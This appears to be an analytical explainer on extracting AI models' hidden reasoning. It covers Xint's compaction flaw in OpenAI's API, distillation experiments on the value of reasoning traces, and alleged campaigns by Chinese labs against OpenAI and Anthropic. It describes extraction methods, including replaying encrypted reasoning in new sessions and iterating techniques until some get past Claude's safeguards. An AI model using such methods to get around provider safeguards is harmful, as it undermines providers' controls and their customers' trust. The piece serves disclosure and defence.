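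For most of the problems, the two counts were close, and this held for all the models tested. If the decoding model had been summarizing, the recovered text would have been consistently too short, and if it had been inventing text, it could have repeatedly produced roughly the right length only by chance. Both explanations are hard to believe over 120 problems.

But a trace can have the right length and the wrong wording. Replacing "multiply" with "divide", for example, reverses the meaning and barely changes the length. Panfilov and colleagues say they could not verify every token, since they had no original to compare against either, and they call the match a good indicator of faithful extraction rather than a guarantee. For OpenAI's models, the group often had to make several attempts at the same item and keep the best. If closeness in length helped decide which attempt was best, some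 of the agreement comes from that selection.

The researchers also point out that their decoded traces contained secrets that appeared nowhere in the input. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the decoding model could have made those secrets up. Most of the private items from real users are more convincing because they also appeared in the visible part of the same log. A model might guess a common first name, but not an API key, which is a long random string. Unless the decoding model had also been given the visible log, it must have copied those keys correctly from the hidden reasoning.

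That was a different method with different models doing the copying, so it does not directly confirm Xint's result. But it shows that language models can copy hidden reasoning accurately enough to preserve random strings. This finding, the style of Xint's excerpt, and the correct handling of random numbers make it very likely that Xint recovered the substance of Sol's reasoning, and probably most of the wording.

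Xint kept the encrypted reasoning item from its test, and OpenAI has the key, so OpenAI could quickly settle the remaining questions by decrypting the item and comparing the original with the recovered text. Ideally, it would do this for a few dozen puzzles of different lengths. OpenAI may have made a similar comparison before it confirmed the flaw and paid for the report, but it has not published one.

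OpenAI could make such comparisons when it measured how often attackers could extract reasoning from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because it had access to the original reasoning. In summarizing those tests, O'Shei does not say how closely the extracted text had to match the original for an attempt to count as a success.

Outsiders can no longer repeat Xint's test, because OpenAI has closed the route. They could instead ask an open-weight model, whose reasoning anyone can read, to copy its own traces, then count the errors in the copies. That would give a rough idea of how often models alter text they are supposed to copy, though Sol's error rate might be higher or lower.

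### Which models and users were affected

Xint recovered reasoning from its own requests and did not claim that it could reach anyone else's. This is the biggest difference from the work of Panfilov's group, which read reasoning from strangers' published logs. To read a stranger's reasoning, an attacker would have needed that person's encrypted item, and OpenAI's server would have had to accept it from another account. It is not publicly known whether the server still accepted items from other accounts after the August fix.

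On the published evidence, the flaw let customers see only how Sol had reasoned about their own questions. OpenAI has commercial and safety reasons for keeping that reasoning secret, but nobody else's privacy was at stake.

Xint is known to have extracted reasoning only from Sol. It did not test the related models Terra and Luna, but they ran on the same API, and the August rule probably protected them no better.

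It also did not test GPT-6 Astra. That is understandable, since Xint found the flaw in August and the model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated September 3. But the flaw stayed open for another 50 days, and for most of that time Astra was the more valuable target.

There are reasons to suspect that Astra was affected too. The gap was in the OpenAI API's rules about which model could read what, not in a particular model. Astra also often revealed its reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests. The system card's chapter on robustness has sections on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) and prompt injection, but none on extracting reasoning.

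However, Xint's method needed the model to cooperate during compaction, and OpenAI may have trained Astra to refuse or handled its compactions differently. It is reasonable to suspect that Astra was exposed, but without a test we can't confirm it.

Xint's findings also don't show whether other providers had a similar flaw, because compaction smuggling depended on how OpenAI's compaction feature treated reasoning.

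Nobody else is known to have used the flaw, but that is less reassuring than it would be for most security flaws. After a network break-in, the victim may find unfamiliar software or missing files, and stolen customer data may turn up for sale. Someone who used this flaw would have been a paying customer making requests that the API accepted, and any evidence they left would be on OpenAI's computers.

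OpenAI is therefore the only party that could search for earlier misuse, and even its search might miss some cases. It stores responses for 30 days by default, so by the time of the fix it may no longer have had the text of ordinary requests from August and most of September. It would have even less text from customers with a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI might still find suspicious patterns in its billing records, such as an account that ran far more compactions than its conversations needed, but a busy agent can produce a similar pattern.

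After the August fix closed the most obvious way to read hidden reasoning, anyone who still wanted to read it needed another method. Xint found one within weeks while working on its own product, so another team could have done the same.

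## How much does hidden reasoning help to train a rival model?

Xint did not report training a model to test Becker's claim about large-scale distillation. For the claim to hold, an attacker would have had to collect traces in bulk, and a student model trained on them would have had to outperform one trained on the answers and reasoning summaries that OpenAI's customers can already get. Researchers have tested what traces add in several experiments since 2025, with results ranging from large gains to worse performance.

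### What a student imitates

To distill a language model, a developer shows the student a question followed by the teacher's text. Training then adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that it assigns that text a higher probability. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

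−Σ log P(r, y | x)

Here x is the question, r is the teacher's reasoning trace, y is the teacher's answer, and P is the probability the student assigns to that trace and answer. The sum covers every example the teacher answered correctly. Training on answers alone leaves out r.

A model writes one token at a time, so each example contributes one term per token. The traces of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged about 6,100 tokens in one experiment. Training on a trace of that length corrects the student thousands of times, compared with a few dozen times for a short answer.

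That experiment comes from *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), which also includes an example problem. Given the vectors a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2), the task is to find the number k for which ka + b points in the same direction as a − 3b, or in the opposite direction.

A student model trained only on the result, −1/3, learns to write −1/3 after this question. That doesn't help it with the next pair of vectors, although a student trained on thousands of such results may learn some patterns.

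In practice, a model's answer usually includes some working. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini worked out the two vectors, (k − 3, 2k + 2) and (10, −4), and used the fact that the components of parallel vectors are in the same ratio:

(k − 3)/10 = (2k + 2)/(−4)

This gives −4k + 12 = 20k + 20, so k = −1/3. A student can learn to write solutions like this one, and for a routine problem there is little else to learn.

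A trace also contains the steps that lead to the equation. The paper's trace begins with what "same or opposite direction" means, concludes that one vector must be a multiple of the other, and later checks whether a negative multiple is allowed. It is, and with k = −1/3 the vectors point in opposite directions. On a hard problem, the dead ends in a trace would give the student examples of recovering from a mistake, which polished solutions lack.

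GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning summary for this problem would be poor training material. It describes a plan to "compute k as a + b", which makes no sense, and then solve the resulting equations, but it contains no equations.

### Some of the gain is damage avoided

Zhang and colleagues could not see GPT-5.4 mini's traces, so they trained another model to write plausible ones from the question, the answer and the summary. The trace in the vector example is one of these reconstructions. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, on reconstructed traces for 10,000 questions. It scored 76.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers alone.

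Panfilov and colleagues cite these two numbers as evidence that training on traces brings large gains over training on answers. They don't mention that Qwen had scored 71.2% before any of this training. Training on the reconstructed traces therefore raised its score by 4.8 points, while training on the answers lowered it by 2.8. That drop accounts for more than a third of the difference between the two results.

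Training on summaries and answers together was far worse, at 19.8%. Unhelpful summaries alone are unlikely to wipe out abilities Qwen already had, so the training may have broken something basic, such as the format of Qwen's answers.

The researchers also used R1 as the teacher. Its real traces are public, so they could compare them directly with everything else. For this test they wrote the summaries themselves, with the help of a model. Qwen's scores, in percent, were:

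| Training material | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 |
| Real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

Real traces raised the MATH500 score by only one point, possibly because Qwen's developers had already prepared it well for that kind of problem. On JEEBench, which has harder physics, chemistry and mathematics questions, they raised the score by more than 15 points. Reconstructed traces produced roughly half that gain. This is good evidence that a student model can learn things from traces that it doesn't learn from answers, at least in subjects where it has a lot left to learn.

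But a second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got worse at programming after training on R1's real traces. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 13.1% to 9.8%. The researchers suspect that the mathematical style of the reasoning doesn't suit programming tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen learned about as much from R1's free traces as from the traces reconstructed for GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 76.0% on MATH500 with the reconstructions and 72.2% with R1's traces, did equally well with either on JEEBench, and did better with R1's traces on LiveCodeBench. Llama did better with R1's traces on MATH500 and JEEBench. A developer could have skipped GPT-5.4 mini, which is not surprising, since R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. Zhang and colleagues expect the hidden model's output to be more useful when that model is much stronger than any the attacker can use openly.

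### When long traces hurt

A student model can also be too small to learn well from its teacher's traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They trained each student twice, once on a reasoning model's long traces and once on an ordinary model's short step-by-step solutions, and averaged each version's scores on five mathematics tests.

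Short solutions were better training material for every student model with up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces were better for every student with 7 billion or more. The Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0 when trained on long traces and 34.2 when trained on short solutions. The one with 32 billion averaged 73.0 with long traces and 59.3 with short solutions. Students that are too small apparently copy the style of long reasoning without being able to follow it. Training most changed the probability of words like "wait" and "but".

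Mixing long traces with short solutions is a simple remedy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on one part long traces to four parts short solutions, higher than when trained on either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) lists several other studies in which small students did badly on long traces or failed to gain from the strongest teacher, but notes that training small models on the long traces of strong ones has nevertheless become the main approach.

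Li and colleagues compared the trained students only with each other. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiment for the Qwen students and included each student's score before training, which in most cases was higher than its score afterward. They do not establish the cause, but one plausible reason is that the developers of these models had already trained them heavily on mathematics, and more training on solutions from another source disrupted what they had learned.

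They then looked for tasks where a student had more to gain. From a collection of unusual reasoning puzzles, they kept the 15 on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Training on traces now consistently helped on 11 of the 15 tasks with one pair of teachers and on 10 with another. This selection favored distillation, but a real attacker would also target skills their own model lacks. Stronger teachers helped more mostly because they solved more problems, and so supplied more correct examples, rather than because they reasoned better in each one.

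These failures are not very reassuring for OpenAI, because they occurred mainly with small student models or with skills the students already had. A company trying to catch up with GPT-5.6 Sol would probably train a much larger model and concentrate on the tasks where Sol was ahead.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Such a company would probably also use reinforcement learning after distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on the same mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning beat distillation for almost every model. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both, though the researchers only had the resources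 to test the combination on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

The combination works because reinforcement learning can reward only successes that actually happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. In 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success, so training almost never has anything to reward. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 56%. The student would still fail 19 times out of 20, and an ordinary test would show little improvement, but reinforcement learning could now make the successful approach more common.

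*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* uses the term "reasoning boundary" for the limit of what a model can solve when given many attempts. Distillation extends that limit more efficiently than reinforcement learning, which is better at raising first-attempt accuracy. CNAS describes the interaction between the two as a cycle in which a better starting model solves more of the training problems and so learns from more advanced examples.

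Javaheri and colleagues also tested real hidden reasoning, using a variant of the Stolen Thoughts attack to obtain full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They trained one copy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on these traces, and another copy on approximate traces that a different small model had written from the official summaries and answers. After reinforcement learning, the two copies performed about equally well.

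In a similar test with an open teacher model, the student trained on approximate traces was behind after distillation, but reinforcement learning then closed almost the whole gap. The traces apparently only had to bring harder problems within the student's reach. If that holds generally, stolen reasoning is worth little more to a rival than what it can reconstruct from text the companies willingly provide.

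This result may not hold generally, because the student models were small, all the tasks were mathematical, and the researchers deliberately avoided the companies' best models. They expect similar results for long programming tasks, because an agent produces a lot of visible text while it works, but they did not test that.

### OpenAI's own experiment

OpenAI reported a different result on November 20, and its figures appear in the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces. Both copies also got a light round of reinforcement learning.

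OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as the programs inside web browsers. With the largest allowance for reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count, the scores in percent were:

| Test | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
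| ExploitBench after reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student with full traces scored higher on both tests at both stages. Unlike in the experiment by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning did not remove the difference. It shrank on SEC-bench Pro, from 11.8 points to 7.8, but grew on ExploitBench, from 6.4 to 9.8.

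The lead depended on how long the student could reason. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the other student scored 13.6%, probably because the other student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before finishing. This matters more to someone who wants a cheap, fast model than to someone willing to pay for a difficult attack.

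The teacher's tasks in this experiment were legitimate, but one of the tests measured skill at exploiting weaknesses. OpenAI concludes that full traces, even from permitted work, can teach skills beyond the original tasks. As O'Shei notes, the company uses this conclusion to justify protecting reasoning in areas such as offensive security, where the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI ran the experiment itself and has a commercial interest in keeping its traces secret.

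OpenAI's reported comparison also lacks a student trained on reconstructed traces, which are summaries that another model has expanded into approximate traces. A competent attacker would probably use these, because Zhang and colleagues found unexpanded summaries to be poor training material. Javaheri and colleagues used expanded summaries in their comparison for the same reason. The advantage of 8 to 10 points therefore probably overstates what an attacker gains from exact traces, though nobody knows by how much. In the R1 experiment, which didn't use reinforcement learning, real traces still beat reconstructed ones by 7 points on JEEBench.

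日本時事新聞 also gives no score for the student before training or for a student trained on answers alone. Without the first score, nobody can tell whether the summaries helped the student or harmed it, as they did in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The report also omits the student's size and the number of traces, which matters because small students often do badly on long traces. OpenAI plans further tests with other students and training methods.

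### What else a rival would need

In OpenAI's experiment, reinforcement learning raised scores more than the choice of training text did. On SEC-bench Pro, it added 29 points for the student trained on summaries and 25 for the one trained on full traces, which finished about 8 points ahead. An attacker cannot extract this second stage of training from an API as they might extract a trace. They need difficult problems, programs that check the answers, and enough computing power for the student to make a huge number of attempts. Javaheri and colleagues call reinforcement learning the most compute-intensive part of training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

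The rival also needs a capable model to start from, because 10,000 traces can't replace a model's initial training. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen scored 43.7% on JEEBench after training on traces reconstructed for GPT-5.4 mini, about half of GPT-5.4 mini's 85.1%.

More data helps. Qwen scored 67.0% on MATH500 after training on 5,000 questions, which was worse than the untrained model, and 80.8% after training on 15,000. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs an attacker obtains and how much computing power is available for training.

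Collecting the outputs might be the cheap part. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces with their method, which the providers have since blocked, would cost about $720. They assumed 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per trace, or 120 million of each in total. At Claude Haiku 4.5's prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, that comes to $120 for input and $600 for output.

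The $720 covers only the cheap model that wrote out the traces. Unless the attacker takes the traces from other people's published logs, they must first pay for the better model to produce the reasoning, at a higher price per token. The estimate also assumes that each trace needs only one attempt, which was reasonable for Haiku but not for GPT-5.6 Luna. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 10,000 answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28, before reconstructing any traces.

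None of these sums would deter a company that can afford to train a large model. Its main cost would be the training itself, which it would have to pay for however it got its data.

### How far Xint's claim holds up

Xint could not prove that its copies were exact, but this hardly matters for training. Student models have learned well from traces that another model invented to fit a summary, so a few changed words in a genuine trace would do little harm. The method also worked at the highest reasoning setting, so it could probably also have extracted the long traces that help large student models.

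The "large-scale" part of the claim is weak. Becker gives no success rate or total number of traces. Even the smallest student model that Zhang and colleagues trained needed more than 5,000 questions before reconstructed traces improved its performance on MATH500, and a serious attempt to copy a leading model would probably need far more. Someone sending that many unusual requests might have hit OpenAI's limits or had their accounts closed. Xint has not published evidence that the method would work in bulk, though it may have had good reason to think so.

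It is also uncertain how much better a rival's model would have become. The experiments with mathematics suggest that exact traces add little once a rival reconstructs approximate ones and then uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's experiment suggests that exact traces give a substantial advantage in cybersecurity, but it compared them with a weaker alternative. Nobody has published a test of the case that would matter most, a large student model learning from Sol on tasks where open models are well behind.

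Townsend's more cautious wording, that the flaw could potentially have made it cheaper to distill a rival model, fits this evidence better than Xint's does. The flaw gave access to a better kind of training data than OpenAI meant to provide, and a company that already had the computing power and a good model of its own could probably have used it.

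## Who has tried to collect hidden reasoning at scale?

Nobody has publicly linked any campaign to compaction smuggling. The campaigns that AI companies have described used other methods, and OpenAI says it had shut down the one against its models by July 28, before Xint found the compaction flaw. But these campaigns show how much effort some companies will put into getting hidden reasoning.

### The July campaign against OpenAI

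OpenAI made this campaign public on September 30. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got a model to write it out in another, much as Panfilov's group did in its tests.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to July 1. The activity grew until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI found that 4,000 users had sent 16,000 prompts that fit the pattern of an extraction attempt. By July 28, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

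CyberScoop did not report how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded or how much reasoning the operators obtained. If every prompt had produced a complete trace, the operators would have collected more in those two days than the 10,000 traces that Zhang and colleagues used to train a small model, but only a twentieth of what Panfilov's group decoded from public logs. They probably obtained fewer, because the researchers had needed several tries at many of OpenAI's items. The operators could still have obtained much more over the whole month, and OpenAI could count only the attempts it recognized.

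Each user sent four of these prompts on average. A curious customer could send four odd requests, so OpenAI presumably noticed the campaign by comparing many accounts. Fewer than 4,000 people probably controlled the 4,000 accounts. CyberScoop reports that, according to security experts at Google and elsewhere, Chinese AI companies buy thousands of accounts on black and gray markets.

OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. OpenAI does not know whether the rest was connected. The figures in CyberScoop's report do not separate the core cluster from the rest, so Moonshot's share of the 16,000 prompts could be most of them or a small part. Some of the earliest activity may have come from Panfilov's group, but eight researchers can't account for 15,000 users.

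CyberScoop also points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot, so for now the accusation rests on OpenAI's word. OpenAI could have good evidence, such as payment records and network addresses, and be keeping it private so that the operators don't learn how they were identified.

OpenAI had been more cautious in July. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. That was on July 22, two days before the campaign's busiest period. Brockman was already judging the quality of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, so the prompts of July 24 and 25 can't explain why it was good and could only have helped with a later version.

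### Seven campaigns against Claude

The numbers are far larger in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September. Anthropic attributes campaigns against its Claude models to seven labs based in China. It gives the number of exchanges, meaning requests with Claude's replies, for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | How the lab got reasoning, according to Anthropic |
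|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Had Claude write it out in its replies |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | Replayed encrypted reasoning in new sessions |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Replayed encrypted reasoning in new sessions |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Recorded traces, method not explained |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | No extraction of traces described |
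| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | No extraction of traces described |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | No extraction of traces described |

The five counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and four fifths of them were Alibaba's. Its campaign was far more conspicuous than the activity of OpenAI's suspicious users. At its peak, more than 3,500 Alibaba accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account.

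The totals are a poor measure of how much hidden reasoning the labs obtained. Alibaba added an instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible reply. Anthropic calls the results reasoning transcripts, but what a model writes for a reader may differ from its hidden reasoning, so Alibaba may mostly have collected detailed explanations instead of copies of Claude's traces. These explanations would still be useful for training, since student models have learned well from approximate traces.

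Anthropic counted more than 3 million exchanges from Zhipu over ten days in June. In most of them, the lab was sending reasoning it had recorded back through Claude to tidy it up for training, so one stolen trace could account for several exchanges.

Moonshot and DeepSeek came closest to what OpenAI described. Both saved the encrypted reasoning from Claude's replies, then had Claude turn it back into readable text in a new session. This relied on the weakness that Matthew Green had reported to Anthropic in May. Anthropic does not say when either lab started, so they may have got the idea from Green's post or started before he wrote it, but rivals were exploiting the weakness by July.

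Another unnamed lab was more systematic. It sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Claude's defenses stopped the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. A provider that blocks 99% of attempts can still lose a great deal of reasoning if the attacker repeats the 1% that succeed.

The remaining labs mostly collected ordinary conversations. Xiaomi took users' sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to generate training data. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax, according to Anthropic, used a shell company to set up a proxy service, which passes customers' requests on to models they could not otherwise reach. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes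 that MiniMax built it to harvest the conversations. That is a reasonable suspicion, but MiniMax could also have built it to make money by reselling access to popular models.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of a single person in Chengdu, and Moonshot passed the material to Anthropic, an American company.

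Anthropic attributes the campaigns "with high confidence" but publishes little of the evidence. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* and explained that it had relied on network addresses, details of the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It also said that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, so interest in those traces predates the replay attacks.

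The September report contains details that network data alone could hardly provide. Anthropic knows that Zhipu's employees switched to another company's model because they thought its safeguards were weaker, and that SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project. The labs apparently discussed their plans with Claude, or at least gave it code that revealed them. Such records would be much stronger evidence than a suspicious address. But outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic competes with all seven labs.

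The count for each lab is less certain than the existence of the campaigns. Some of the accounts Anthropic links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several labs use the same proxy services. Just Security describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests to make the distillation harder to detect. Anthropic may well have assigned some of this traffic to the wrong lab.

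### What the US government alleges

In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory called *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA defends civilian networks. The three agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

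All six companies except StepFun are also on Anthropic's list. That list includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies' summary leaves out. In the summary, the agencies say the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, but they do not claim that it ordered them.

The agencies list the extraction of reasoning among the more advanced tactics, and they say that MiniMax distilled reasoning to improve its M2 model. But many of their examples concern ordinary answers. For example, they accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model and so has no hidden reasoning to extract.

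For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies name the models each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted to copy. They don't explain how they connected the requests to the companies. Intelligence agencies often can't reveal their sources, so this alone is no reason to dismiss the allegations.

The errors in the list are more worrying. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But two of the twelve came out after that period: OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 had already come out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but training on that model's outputs is hardly an attack, since OpenAI released it for anyone to download and build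 on.

These mistakes don't refute the main accusation, which fits what Anthropic and OpenAI have reported separately. But they suggest that nobody checked the details very carefully, and that the advisory is weak evidence for any claim about which model a company copied.

The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time, to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had made the same accusation in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for it, and some credited K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

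Anthropic's September report provides little of the missing evidence. Anthropic writes that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. The only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's cybersecurity skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Anthropic may know more than it has published. Moonshot could also have used Fable's ordinary answers without obtaining its reasoning, which the cheaper Claude models could not read.

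### Does Kimi K3 reason like Claude?

Panfilov and colleagues instead studied how K3 behaves. They took a physics problem about four photons in a ring of seven connected cavities and decoded the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 had produced for it. They then gave K3 the same problem, inserted the first sentence of Opus's reasoning as if K3 had written it, and let K3 continue.

K3's visible answer closely resembled Opus's. Both opened with the heading "Setting Up the Problem", and the next two sentences differed in little more than punctuation and word order. When K3 had to start its own reasoning, its answer used the same physics but had no such heading and worded the explanation differently. The borrowed sentence had influenced the style of the answer, even though the researchers had not inserted anything into the answer itself.

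The idea behind the test is that if K3 had learned from many of Opus's traces and the answers that followed them, a sentence in Opus's style might be enough to make it continue as Opus would. Panfilov and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They present decoded traces as a way to probe whether a model responds unusually strongly to another company's reasoning. An appendix compares Opus's traces with those of K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

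A resemblance like this has several innocent explanations. Language models continue in the style of the text they are given, so K3 might imitate any clear opening sentence. Any competent solution would also mention the same physics early on. With unlimited repulsion between photons, no two can occupy the same cavity, and the usual next step is to treat them as a simpler kind of particle.

A stricter test would give K3 opening sentences from several companies' models, and give Opus's opening sentences to models that nobody suspects of having trained on Claude. If K3 followed Opus much more closely than it followed the other companies' models, and more closely than the comparison models followed Opus, a general tendency to imitate could not explain the result. Researchers would also need to test many problems, since a single striking example may have been picked from hundreds.

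Even a clear result would show only that K3 had learned from text by Claude, not how Moonshot got that text. A large amount of Claude's writing is now on the public internet, including thousands of agent sessions that developers have published. The matching heading and sentences were also in the visible answer, which every customer can read. K3 could have picked up the style of Claude's answers without its developers seeing a hidden trace.

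The same example shows how easy it is to read too much into style. Without Opus's sentence, K3's reasoning began "We need hard-core bosons ring, 4 particles 7 sites". That is much closer to the clipped English researchers have recovered from OpenAI's models than to Opus's complete sentences. Someone could also cite this as evidence that Moonshot copied OpenAI, but models might equally develop this style on their own when training rewards correct answers regardless of grammar.

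The comparison is therefore weak evidence by itself. It slightly supports Anthropic's report that Moonshot extracted reasoning from Opus, but proving that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's hidden reasoning would require Anthropic's records or Moonshot's training data.

### Replies from China and charges of hypocrisy

On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce told the US agencies that their accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, which the agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. But calling distillation neutral doesn't address the agencies' complaint, which is about how the companies got the outputs. Anthropic alleges that they used stolen credit cards, stolen API keys and false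 identities.

CyberScoop asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation but published its article the same day without a reply. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the accusation came amid growing tension between Washington and Beijing over AI. This tension gives both sides reasons to exaggerate. American companies want protection from cheaper rivals, and the Chinese government has little to gain from admitting that its leading labs depend on American models.

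Other critics find the American companies' complaints hard to take seriously. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* treats the two companies' objections to data theft as a joke. AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. Google complained about a campaign that had sent Gemini over 100,000 requests, and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

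Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's accusations alongside a lawsuit that the company settled in September 2025. Authors had accused Anthropic of training its models on books it downloaded in bulk from pirate libraries, when it could have bought and scanned them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Both disputes are partly about how a company obtained its training material.

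The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't change whether the campaigns took place. It does weaken the claims that American labs deserve special sympathy and that training on someone else's text without permission is theft only when a Chinese company does it. The campaigns also harmed people the critics' argument doesn't cover. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers never agreed to have their conversations sent to Anthropic, and the owners of the stolen cards and keys never agreed to pay for the accounts.

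## Can providers stop hidden reasoning from leaking?

OpenAI closed the compaction route on October 23, but Xint argued that fixing this one feature might not be enough. According to The Hacker News, Xint thinks any step on the server that reads a model's decrypted reasoning and also follows the user's instructions could leak that reasoning.

### A step that reads secrets and takes orders

Taken literally, the argument applies to far more than compaction. When a model answers a question, it reads the reasoning it has just written and follows the user's instructions about the answer. This ordinary use meets both of Xint's conditions, so a provider could not remove every such step without giving up reasoning models.

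Providers can't use the usual fix for a confused deputy, which is to give the program only the access that the person asking already has. A web server, for example, should fetch only the files its visitor may see. But the model has to use the hidden reasoning on behalf of customers who aren't allowed to read it.

Some leakage is unavoidable because a good answer always reveals something about the reasoning behind it. Green could recover a secret just from how long a model had reasoned. But a provider can realistically make complete traces so hard to get that collecting them in bulk isn't worth the trouble.

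Xint's argument is still useful here because some steps need less than others. A summarizer needs the trace but has no obvious need to follow the customer's instructions. Compaction needs the trace and perhaps a few instructions about what to keep, but its output goes back to a model, so the provider can decide which models may read it.

### Keeping reasoning on the server

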